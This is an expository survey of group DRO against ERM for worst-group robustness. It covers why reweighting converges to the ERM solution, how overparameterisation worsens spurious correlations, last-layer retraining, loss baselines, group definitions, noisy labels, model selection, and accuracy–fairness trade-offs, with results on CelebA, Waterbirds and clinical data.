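Group DRO is one of many methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, all such methods end up with the same model as ERM.

Suppose a linear model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and the training data consist of one person with features (1, 2) and label 5. Many parameter settings fit this person exactly, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). With squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the parameters. If training starts at (0, 0), the parameters therefore remain multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. Giving the person a larger weight makes the steps longer but does not change the final parameters.

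The same holds for $n$ people if the model has more than $n$ parameters and no person's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Every training step is then a combination of the $n$ feature vectors, whatever the weights, and only one combination fits all $n$ labels. If the training loss reaches zero, the steps must add up to that combination. Zhai and colleagues show that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weights settle at values above zero.

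In classification, the logistic loss is never exactly zero, so the parameters of a linear model that can separate the classes keep growing as long as training continues. Their direction, which determines the model's decisions, converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. The boundary's position depends on where those examples are, not on how much weight they have.

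A weak $\ell_2$ penalty has little effect. For regression, if the regularised model's training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The penalty must raise the training loss substantially before the weights can matter. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, ERM, balanced weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, and with a penalty of 10 they did not.

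The theorems apply to linear models and to extremely wide, fully connected neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For classification with neural networks, they also require a penalty, because otherwise the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. Practical networks are narrower and may learn differently. The theorems also describe the outcome of very long training, so they do not rule out a benefit from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easier tasks but doubt that it works in general, because earlier benchmarks on more realistic data showed little advantage over ERM even with early stopping. These conditions may be why group DRO could still beat ERM on Waterbirds after 300 passes.

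### Why a larger model can be worse for a small group

If reweighting has no effect in the limit, the model's own tendencies determine which of the many perfectly fitting solutions it reaches. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this by training networks of different sizes on CelebA, with examples weighted so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. As the networks grew, the training error fell to zero, but the worst group's test error rose above 60%. Average test error fell over the same range.

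One explanation is that large models fit the training data with as little memorisation as possible. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training birds appear on their usual background and 50 do not. A network that judges by the background gets the 950 right and has to memorise the other 50. Judging by the bird itself is harder. Suppose it gives the wrong answer for 16% of all birds, so that the network would have to memorise 160. A large network therefore uses the background, although it then fails on every new bird in an unusual place. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so when they have a large weight in the loss it has to rely on the bird.

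To prove that this can happen, the researchers analysed logistic regression with one feature that truly reflects the label, one spurious feature and many pure noise features, which let the model memorise individual examples. Among models that fit all the training data, training selects the one with the smallest parameters, and memorising an example requires larger parameters. The squared size of the parameters grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the true feature, so training favours the spurious feature. With enough noise features, the worst group's error is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. Without them, the reweighted model's error on its worst group can be below one quarter.

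This theorem requires the majority groups to be at least 2,000 times as large as the minority groups, and the spurious feature to be almost free of noise. In a simulation with less extreme data, where 90% of examples were from the majority, larger models still did worse on the worst group. But when the groups were equal in size, or the spurious feature was uninformative, larger models did better on it.

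This explanation implies that discarding majority examples should work better than giving them less weight. If the developer keeps only 50 of the 950 usual birds, a model that relies on the background must still memorise 50 of the remaining 100, but one that relies on the bird must memorise only about 16. On CelebA, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a large network on 3.4% of the images, with equal numbers from each group. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network trained on all the images, and both had an average error of about 11%. A drawback is that this leaves very little training data. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 examples, so balancing the groups cuts the dataset to 224 images.

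### Retraining only the last layer

A developer can avoid discarding so much data by training most of the network on the full dataset. The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numerical features, and the last layer combines these into a decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training often learns good features for small groups, but that the last layer gives those features too little weight.

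They tested this by training networks on Waterbirds with ERM and showing them birds on a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background during training scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Both did nearly as well on grey backgrounds as a network trained only on such images, which scored 95.5%, so they had learned to recognise the birds.

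Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the data with ERM, without group labels.
2. Take a smaller set of examples with group labels that the network has not trained on, and discard examples until every group is the same size.
3. Keep the features fixed and fit a new last layer to this balanced set, using logistic regression with a penalty that removes irrelevant features.

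Refitting only the last layer on new examples avoids zero training loss because the features do not fit those examples perfectly. The penalised last layer can also memorise far less than the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the original training data for this step worked much less well, probably because the network had already fitted those examples. On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy was within three points of group DRO's published figures. The method needs group labels only for the smaller set of new examples, and refitting the last layer takes minutes even on a large dataset.

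Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the features do not contain. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and trained networks to distinguish the vehicles. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the features contained much less usable information about the vehicle. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also discard useful information before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to selected features from all the layers.

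The balance of the new examples seems to matter more than whether they are new. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that balancing only the classes, such as blond and not blond, achieved 94% of the performance of full group balancing on average over four datasets, compared with 76% without balancing. Class balancing needs no group labels, and the result seemed to show that refitting the last layer was useful in itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the two stages, with the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly helped only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They attribute much of the earlier gain from class balancing to a poor comparison model, which the 2023 study had trained with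 a balancing technique that can harm the worst group.

### Large pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues had used pretrained networks, so starting from a pretrained model does not by itself prevent the failure, but it does seem to change the effect of model size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues trained image and language models of many sizes with ERM. Larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the finding that larger networks did worse on CelebA, because that experiment used group weights and theirs did not. Pham and colleagues still recommend group DRO when group labels are available, since it generally beat ERM on the worst group in their tests.

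In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and balanced the classes in several ways. With a suitable balancing method, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points for models that fitted their training data completely, and by up to 40 points for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either did not improve worst-group accuracy or reduced it.

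LaBonte and colleagues found that giving the rarer class more weight initially helped on CelebA and the online comments, but by the end of long training runs worst-group accuracy had fallen to about the level without balancing. They attribute the fall to overfitting to the smallest group, whose few examples had a very large influence, and note that a well-chosen stopping point seems to prevent it.

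Many developers now train only a small part of a large model, which limits memorisation but does not by itself protect small groups. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its experiments suggest that when the training data contain a spurious correlation, fitting a new last layer or learning a short text prompt can make CLIP less reliable for the worst group.

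For much larger models, the need for strong regularisation probably depends on how closely fine-tuning fits the data. Many passes over a few thousand records could bring every group's loss near zero, whereas one pass over a large and varied dataset probably would not. But a few remaining errors are not enough to make group DRO effective. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, BERT reached about 99% training accuracy on MultiNLI, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy was within a point of ERM's unless they stopped training early.

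## Choosing the groups, the loss and the settings

Strong regularisation leaves a network with some training errors, and group DRO then shifts those errors between groups. The outcome depends on choices the developer makes before training: which groups to compare, how to compare their losses, and which settings to try. Published results for group DRO differ partly because researchers made these choices differently.

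### When one group is harder to predict

In the two-group example, everyone in group B has the label 1, so a model could predict B perfectly. Suppose instead that half of B have the label 0 and half have the label 2, and that no feature separates them. The best prediction for B is still 1, but its squared loss is now 1. This is B's irreducible error, the loss that remains for a group even with the best predictor the features allow. B's risk becomes $(1-t)^2 + 1$, while A's is still $t^2$.

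The extra error is a constant, so it does not change the ERM solution. It does change the group DRO solution, because B now has the higher risk at every prediction below 1, and training therefore raises $t$ to 1. Going from 0.9 to 1 lowers B's risk only from 1.01 to 1.00 but raises A's from 0.81 to 1.00. If the developer subtracts each group's irreducible error from its risk before comparing the groups, training balances $t^2$ against $(1-t)^2$ and stops at 0.5.

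| Objective | Prediction | A's risk | B's risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| Group DRO, raw losses | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group DRO, losses above each group's minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.35 |

Both versions of group DRO are defensible. Comparing raw losses follows minimax fairness literally, so any gain for B, however small, outweighs any loss for A. Comparing each group's loss above its minimum measures how much the group gives up by sharing a model with the other. But the minimum depends on which features the developer collected. Credit files contain less information about minority applicants, and a lender who subtracts the resulting error takes that shortage as given. The subtracted constants are also easy to abuse, because any fixed weighting of the groups, including ERM's, can be justified by some choice of them.

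Good estimates of the minimum are hard to get. Martinez and colleagues show that for log loss the risk of a group has two parts:

$$R_g(f) = H(Y \mid X, g) + \mathbb{E}_{x \mid g}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, g)\,\|\,f(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when the features and the group's true probabilities are known, and no model can reduce it. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A developer who measures the loss sees only the sum of the two terms.

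Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, ran into this problem with models that assign probabilities to text. They treated topics as groups and trained for the worst mixtures of topics. With raw log loss, the models concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. The researchers therefore replaced the loss on a sentence $x$ from topic $z$ with a baselined loss:

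$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

The first term is the log probability of the sentence under the best possible model of its topic, and the second is its log probability under the model in training. Nobody knows the first term, so Oren and colleagues fitted each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, and used that model's average loss to estimate the topic's difficulty. A simple model overestimates the difficulty, but this doesn't change which topic is worst if the overestimate is the same for every topic. If the simple model does especially badly on one topic, the developer subtracts too much from that topic's loss, and training gives that topic too little weight.

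One study trained language models on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire, then tested them on reviews alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, compared with 43 for ordinary training on the mixture. The new method lowered the latter by 5.5 points, closing about half of the gap. Grouping by topic and using the baseline probably both contributed.

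### Baselines for rare outcomes

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict events such as death in hospital, with patients grouped by age, sex or race and ethnicity. Log loss depends heavily on how common the event is. Among patients at Stanford's hospitals, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. Predicting each group's own death rate for all its patients gives a log loss of 0.171 for the older group and 0.037 for the younger. Under ERM, the order of the groups' losses followed their death rates with few exceptions and was almost unrelated to how well the model ranked patients within each group. Group DRO on raw log loss therefore tends to put its weight on the group with the highest death rate.

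The two figures, 0.171 and 0.037, are the marginal entropies of the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this quantity, $H_g$, when updating the group weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q(\ell_g - H_g)}$$

Subtracting a group's marginal entropy corrects for how common the outcome is, but not for how well the features predict it. Two groups with the same death rate get the same baseline even if one group's records are much less informative. The subtraction can also overcorrect. Because log loss can't go below zero, the lower limit of the adjusted loss is −0.037 for the younger group and −0.171 for the older one, so the younger group would look worse off even if a model predicted both groups perfectly.

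Their other variant multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta_q(1-\mathrm{AUC}_g)}$, so the group in which the model ranks patients least accurately gains the most weight. The model is still trained on the weighted log loss, because training directly on AUC rewards good ranking regardless of calibration. The ERM model had an AUC of 0.73 both for patients aged 18 to 30 and for those aged 75 to 90, so the AUC variant would at first raise both groups' weights by the same factor. Log loss would give more weight to the older group, which has about six times the death rate.

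Differences in AUC can be partly irreducible too, because the features may rank patients less well in some groups than in others. Giving a group's log loss more weight also may not raise its AUC. Rare outcomes make both measures noisy. Pfohl and colleagues estimated the marginal entropy from each training batch of 512 patients. A random batch contains, on average, 0.7 deaths among patients aged 30 to 45, and about half of all batches contain none. In those batches, the estimated entropy is zero and the AUC is undefined. Neither variant made group DRO reliably better than ERM in their hospital data.

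### Groups that include the outcome

A developer can define groups by demographics alone or by each combination of demographics and outcome, which puts women who died and women who survived in separate groups. Including the outcome makes training account for both missed cases and false alarms in each demographic group. It also rebalances the classes, which can have a far larger effect than the demographic grouping.

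As an extreme example, suppose 2% of patients in every demographic group die and the features do not help predict death. ERM predicts a 2% risk for everyone, and so does group DRO with demographic groups. If the groups are also defined by outcome, the log loss is $-\ln p$ for patients who died and $-\ln(1-p)$ for those who survived, where $p$ is the predicted risk. The larger of the two is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so group DRO predicts a 50% risk for everyone, although no demographic group was at a disadvantage.

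Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in Boston from statistics on the 10,000 most frequent words in clinicians' notes. They used groups of this kind, combining age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome. There were eight in all, ranging from 0.4% to 57% of the data. They included outcome because ordinary training gave poor predictions for patients who later died. The table gives accuracy in percent.

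| Training | Average | Worst group | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of the eight groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax training | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |

Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by 53.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 13.3. Equal sampling, which makes deaths half of the training examples, accounts for 47.8 points of the gain and 10.1 points of the drop. Minimax training adds a further 5.8 points for the worst group and lowers the average by another 3.2. The experiment does not include a model that balances only deaths and survivals, so the effects of class balance and demographic balance can't be separated exactly. But the worst group under ERM was almost certainly one of the groups of patients who died, and balancing the classes is the obvious remedy for that.

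In a second experiment, the same researchers classified images of seven types of skin lesion, using the diagnoses rather than demographics as the groups. The worst group's squared error fell from 1.38 with ERM to 0.64 with equal sampling and 0.56 with minimax training. When they grouped the Adult census data by sex and ethnicity but not by outcome, a linear model's worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with both ERM and minimax training.

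Changing the decision threshold can often achieve the same result as rebalancing the classes. Suppose 10% of patients die. Giving deaths and survivals equal total weight multiplies the predicted odds of death by nine, so a flexible model assigns 50% to a patient whose true risk is 10%. A developer could make the same decisions with an ERM model by flagging everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, and the probabilities would stay calibrated. In the intensive-care experiment, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.16 with ERM to 0.32 with minimax training. The experiment did not test ERM with a lower threshold, so it does not show how much of the gain required a new training objective.

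More recent evidence supports this. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models on chest X-rays and measured accuracy for combinations of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 41.7% with ERM, 69.6% with group DRO using only race labels, and 70.0% with group DRO using only gender labels. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes, without demographic labels in training, gave about 71%. Group DRO and class balancing both reduced average accuracy from 88.6% to about 81%. Race, gender and class labels all produced similar improvements, so most of the gain probably comes from class balance.

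### Groupings that miss the cause

A performance gap between two groups does not show that training on those groups will close it. One chest X-ray model did better for one sex than the other, and balancing the sexes in the training data did not help. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and heart monitor wires, which men and women had in different proportions.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built four datasets with this structure from handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-rays, the task was detecting fluid around the lungs. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers and the diagnosis were unrelated. Models trained with ERM relied on such shortcuts, and their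 AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on the test data.

They then trained 306 models, using group DRO and three other methods with up to 15 groupings. The table averages the results for group DRO and for resampling, which draws equally from each group. It shows accuracy for the two groups, such as the two sexes, where a developer would have noticed a gap.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap |
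|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| The visible attribute (such as sex) | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| The visible attribute × the outcome | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| The shortcut (such as a pacemaker) × the outcome | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Both attributes × the outcome | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Four random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |

Defining the groups by the shortcut closed half of the gap between the sexes, whereas defining them by sex did slightly worse than doing nothing. This is because the shortcut misleads the model in 5% of training images of one sex and 20% of the other, so reweighting the two sexes cannot raise the overall share above 20%. Reweighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis can raise it to 50%, the share in the test data.

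Training on the visible attribute lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The drop in the table is about one point, which is smaller than the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that a grouping which misses the cause brings no benefit. One of the other methods, which tries to remove group information from the network's internal features, lost more, up to 0.14 in AUC on the digits.

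Alloula and colleagues also estimated how closely reweighting each set of groups could reproduce the test population, and found that this estimate predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. Developers can rarely make this estimate because they would need to know the shortcut and the test population in advance. The experiments also cover only spurious correlations, so they provide little evidence about a group that does badly because it is small or because its records are less informative. Every model used the same training settings, so group DRO did not get the stronger regularisation it often needs.

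### Wrong, missing and overlapping labels

Group labels often contain errors, especially when a developer infers them from a postcode or a photograph. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is trained on such labels. Let $\gamma_g$ be the share of group $g$'s true members whose recorded label is wrong, and suppose the errors leave the group's size unchanged. A model that meets a fairness condition exactly on the recorded groups can still violate it on the true groups by up to $\gamma_g$.

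Their work concerns equal error rates, but the same argument applies to minimax fairness. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the rates for the recorded group and the true group can differ by at most $\gamma_g$. If 10% of the group labels are wrong, a model with a worst-group error of 20% may have an error of up to 30% on a true group.

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. One, a form of DRO, imposes the fairness condition on every population within a distance $\gamma_g$ of each recorded group. The other uses a small dataset with both true and recorded group labels to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each true group. The researchers tested both on census and credit data after randomly changing between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Both remedies met the fairness conditions on the true groups on average, at every level of error, while ignoring the errors led to larger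 violations as the errors increased. Both remedies also made more prediction mistakes overall than ignoring the errors did. The DRO version generally made the most, because it guards against populations that the actual errors could not have produced.

Group DRO tolerates imperfect groups better than this bound suggests. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA hair-colour experiment with lipstick as a stand-in for gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and wearing glasses, which together with hair colour made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used those four groups and 37.8% with ERM. Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO and resampling performed worse once more than 10% of group labels were wrong, but still beat ERM.

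Omitting a group is riskier. If the developer in the two-group example lists only group A, group DRO predicts 0 for everyone and B's risk is 1.0, compared with 0.81 under ERM. Gourabathina and colleagues prove more generally that there is always some group whose omission either makes group DRO no better than ERM on the remaining groups or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. This does not mean that every omitted group suffers. In their experiment on classifying online comments as toxic or not, they specified only one identity at a time in training (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim) and tested on all identities. Worst-group accuracy was between 62.9% and 66.7% with group DRO, compared with 48.0% with ERM.

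Pfohl and colleagues had to merge groups that were too small. Their category "Other race/ethnicity" combines American Indian and Pacific Islander patients with people who declined to answer and people with no recorded race. Good performance on this category is therefore weak evidence of good performance on any group within it.

The opposite approach, crossing all the attributes, quickly leaves too little data in each group. The Stanford cohort contains 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died. Crossing two sexes with six age bands divides these deaths among 12 groups, an average of fewer than 14 each. A validation set with an eighth of the data would contain one or two deaths per group. Overlapping groups, which MinimaxFair allows, avoid this shortage, but they can miss a problem that affects only Black women. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups more finely neither helped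 nor hurt, but they only doubled the number of groups and did not create very small ones.

### Settings specific to group DRO

Group DRO adds several settings to those of ordinary training, including the step size $\eta_q$ for the group weights. If one group's loss stays 0.1 above another's, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of $e^{0.1\eta_q}$ at each step. With $\eta_q = 1$, it grows tenfold in 23 steps, and with $\eta_q = 0.01$ in about 2,300. A large step size therefore makes the weights follow random variation in a few batches, especially when the outcome is rare, while a small one may leave them almost unchanged when training stops. Pfohl and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with at most 15,000 steps.

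The size of a group adjustment depends on its formula as well as on $C$. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to a group's loss and tried whole values of $C$ from 0 to 5. Pfohl and colleagues tested adding $C/p_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, with $C$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Black patients are 3.9% of the Stanford cohort and white patients are 52.5%, so even the smallest $C$ adds 0.26 to the loss of Black patients and 0.02 to that of white patients. The model's average loss for predicting death is only 0.09, so training would treat the smallest group as the worst off, whatever its actual loss. The first formula with $C = 1$ would add only about 0.01 to the loss of Black patients and less than 0.005 to that of white patients. Poor results from an adjustment that is far too large are not evidence against a moderate one.

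The sampling rule determines how many examples of each group a batch contains. A random batch of 512 patients has about 20 Black patients, and a batch with equal numbers from five racial and ethnic groups has about 102. Pfohl and colleagues use a version of group DRO in which each weight multiplies the group's average loss, so equal sampling only makes the estimates for small groups less noisy. Under ERM, equal sampling changes the objective, because every group then counts equally.

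Training can stop when the average loss on held-out data no longer improves, or when the worst group's loss or AUC no longer does. The choice matters because worst-group performance can peak earlier than average performance. Group DRO's usual benefit depends on this choice when early stopping also keeps the network from fitting every example.

### Choosing a model by its worst group

After training many versions, the developer has to pick one. Average selection takes the version with the best average score on validation data, which tends to undo the purpose of DRO. Worst-group selection takes the one with the best score for its worst group, but that score comes from few examples. If a group has $n$ validation examples and the model's accuracy on it is $p$, a 95% confidence interval is approximately

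$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80%, the interval runs from about 69% to 91% with 50 examples, and from about 79% to 81% with 5,000.

Searching over many settings makes this worse. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 80% on a group of 50, and the errors in their scores are independent. The best score will be about 91% on average. Taking the worst of several groups biases the score downward. A model that is 80% accurate on each of four groups of 50 will have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 74% on average.

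Clinical data with rare outcomes are even noisier. In the Stanford data, the ERM model's test AUC for patients aged 18 to 30 was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.80. The test set had about 42 deaths in this age group, and the validation set had about half as many. Pfohl and colleagues averaged each setting's scores over five models trained on different parts of the training data. This evens out differences between training runs, but all five models are scored on the same few validation patients, so a few unrepresentative deaths affect all five scores.

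A larger validation set helps more. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the usual split, which puts about 90% of the pairs in the training set, with one that used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They did this to measure performance on the rare groups accurately.

Some developers have no group labels even for validation. Gourabathina and colleagues used the lowest accuracy of any outcome class, which doesn't require group labels. This works if the neglected group makes up much of its class. If the group is only 5% of the class, a fall in its accuracy from 80% to 40% lowers the class's accuracy by two points.

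The rule used to select a model can matter more than the training method. Gourabathina and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records grouped by race and gender. With CVaR training, worst-group accuracy was 38.3% when they selected the model by worst-class accuracy and 76.2% when they selected it by worst-group accuracy. ERM scored 72.1% either way. Their own method, which slightly corrects the network's last layer to reduce the mistakes the network tends to make, was much less sensitive to the selection rule, scoring 78.2% and 79.0%. On the CelebA photographs, the gap for CVaR training was much smaller, with scores of 60.2% and 62.2%. A modest validation sample with group labels may therefore help more than a better label-free training method.

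### Comparing DRO with ERM fairly

If researchers tune group DRO by worst-group accuracy and leave ERM at its default settings, they measure the benefit of tuning as well as that of DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing settings for both methods by worst-group validation accuracy, over the same penalty strengths. They tested group adjustments at only one strength so that DRO would not get many more attempts. On each image dataset, DRO still had eight combinations of settings and ERM had three. Luck among five extra attempts can't plausibly explain gains of 28 and 41 points in worst-group accuracy, but it could explain a gain of one or two.

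The comparison by Pfohl and colleagues is uneven in a different way. For the Stanford records, they tried 16 combinations of network settings for standard ERM. They tried 162 combinations of group DRO's own settings, but kept the network settings that had worked best for ERM. These included the strength of dropout, which regularises the network by randomly switching off parts of it during training. Group DRO often needs more regularisation than ERM, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform, despite the larger number of attempts.

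Studies also need to define average accuracy the same way for their results to be comparable. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.0% for ERM, while Gourabathina and colleagues report 84.1%. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, but in the training data most birds appear on their usual background. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted their results to match the training data, and Gourabathina and colleagues probably did not. Without this reweighting, a method that helps small groups can appear to raise average accuracy when it would lower it for the actual population.

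A fair comparison gives ERM and DRO the same number of tuning attempts, searches over regularisation for both, and selects both models by the same rule on the same validation data. If DRO's groups are defined partly by the outcome, the comparison also needs a version of ERM with balanced classes or an adjusted threshold, tuned with the same effort.

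## When protecting the worst-off group must cost accuracy

Group DRO may be less accurate on average than ERM even when both are tuned equally. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the groups need different predictions and the features do not distinguish them. The rest comes from a limited model, limited data or the way researchers measure accuracy.

### Measuring the cost

The accuracy cost of a model $f$ is the fall in average accuracy, at the population's own group mix, against ERM tuned with equal effort:

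$$\text{cost}(f) = \sum_g \gamma_g \big[A_g(f_{\text{ERM}}) - A_g(f)\big]$$

Suppose ERM errs on 5% of a large group and 25% of a small one, and group DRO changes these errors to 7% and 15%. If the small group is 10% of the population, group DRO raises the average error from 7.0% to 7.8%, an accuracy cost of 0.8 points. If the small group is half of the population, group DRO lowers the average error from 15% to 11%, an improvement of four points. The two models have the same average error when the small group is one sixth of the population.

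A test set with an artificial group mix can therefore hide a loss of accuracy. In Martinez and colleagues' intensive-care experiment, minimax training lowered average accuracy over patients by 13.3 points but raised the unweighted average over the eight very unequal groups from 61.9% to 78.3%. Only the first comparison measures the loss of accuracy for that hospital's patients.

The change in average accuracy also differs from the majority group's loss. In the example, the large group loses two points whatever its share of the population. When the small group is a sixth of the population, the average does not change, but the model is less accurate for the group that contains five people in six. Calibration can also get worse without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model reports 30% and 70% for borrowers whose true risks are 10% and 90%. A lender who rejects everyone above 50% makes the same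 decisions as it would with the true risks, but one who sets interest rates by predicted risk overcharges the safe borrowers. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues adds little computation, while MinimaxFair adds more because it trains a complete model in every round.

### The Pareto front of group risks

A model is on the Pareto front if no other model lowers one group's risk without raising another's. In the two-group example, where everyone in A has the label 0 and everyone in B has the label 1, every shared prediction from 0 to 1 is on the front. ERM gives 0.1 and group DRO gives 0.5. Han and colleagues use the term minimax regret for comparing how far each group's loss is above its own minimum. This often gives a different point on the front and reduces accuracy by a different amount.

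*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies decisions based on each person's probability of success, for example of repaying a loan. It finds that the front depends only on the population, the value the decision maker puts on each outcome and the chosen fairness measure, so adjusting the data, the training or the finished model's outputs does not move it. In practice, developers have to estimate the probabilities, so one method may still get closer to the front than another.

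Martinez and colleagues give a formula for the models on the front when data are unlimited, the model can represent any function, and the loss is log loss or squared error. If $\mu_g$ is the weight on group $g$, the best shared predictor is

$$f^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_g \mu_g\, p(x \mid g)\, p(y \mid x, g)}{\sum_g \mu_g\, p(x \mid g)}$$

For a person with features $x$, this formula averages the groups' true outcome probabilities, $p(y \mid x, g)$. A group counts for more if it has a larger weight or if people with these features are more common in it. When the weights equal the population shares, the formula gives the true probability among everyone with features $x$. Any other weights give the probability in a population with a different group mix, so the predictions of a model trained for the worst-off group may be miscalibrated for the actual population.

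A group's risk above its irreducible error depends on how far this shared predictor is from the group's own best one. Consider two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the true probabilities of "yes", and let $w(x)$ be B's share of the total weight at $x$, so that the shared prediction is $(1-w)p_A + w\,p_B$. With squared error, this extra risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid A}\big[w^2 (p_A - p_B)^2\big] \text{ for A} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \mid B}\big[(1-w)^2 (p_A - p_B)^2\big] \text{ for B}$$

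For example, suppose certain features are equally common in both groups, but 20% of people with those features default on a loan in A and 60% do in B. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the prediction is 24%, and the extra squared error is 0.002 for A and 0.130 for B. With equal weights, the prediction is 40% and the extra error is 0.04 for both. Raising B's weight helps B and harms A because the two groups share these features but have different risks.

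### Two cases without a conflict

The extra error is zero for both groups if $p_A(x) = p_B(x)$ for all features $x$, meaning the outcome does not depend on the group once the features are known. Every choice of weights then gives the same predictor. ERM already minimises worst-group risk, so group DRO neither lowers accuracy nor helps the worst-off group. One group may still have a higher risk, because the features may be less informative about the kinds of people common in it. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove that narrowing such a gap always requires raising both groups' errors.

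The conflict also disappears if the features determine the group. No combination of feature values then occurs in both groups, so $w$ is 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, and both terms are zero. In the two-group example, adding group membership as a feature lets the model predict 0 for A and 1 for B. Both groups' risks then fall to zero under ERM and group DRO, and the average risk falls from 0.09 to zero.

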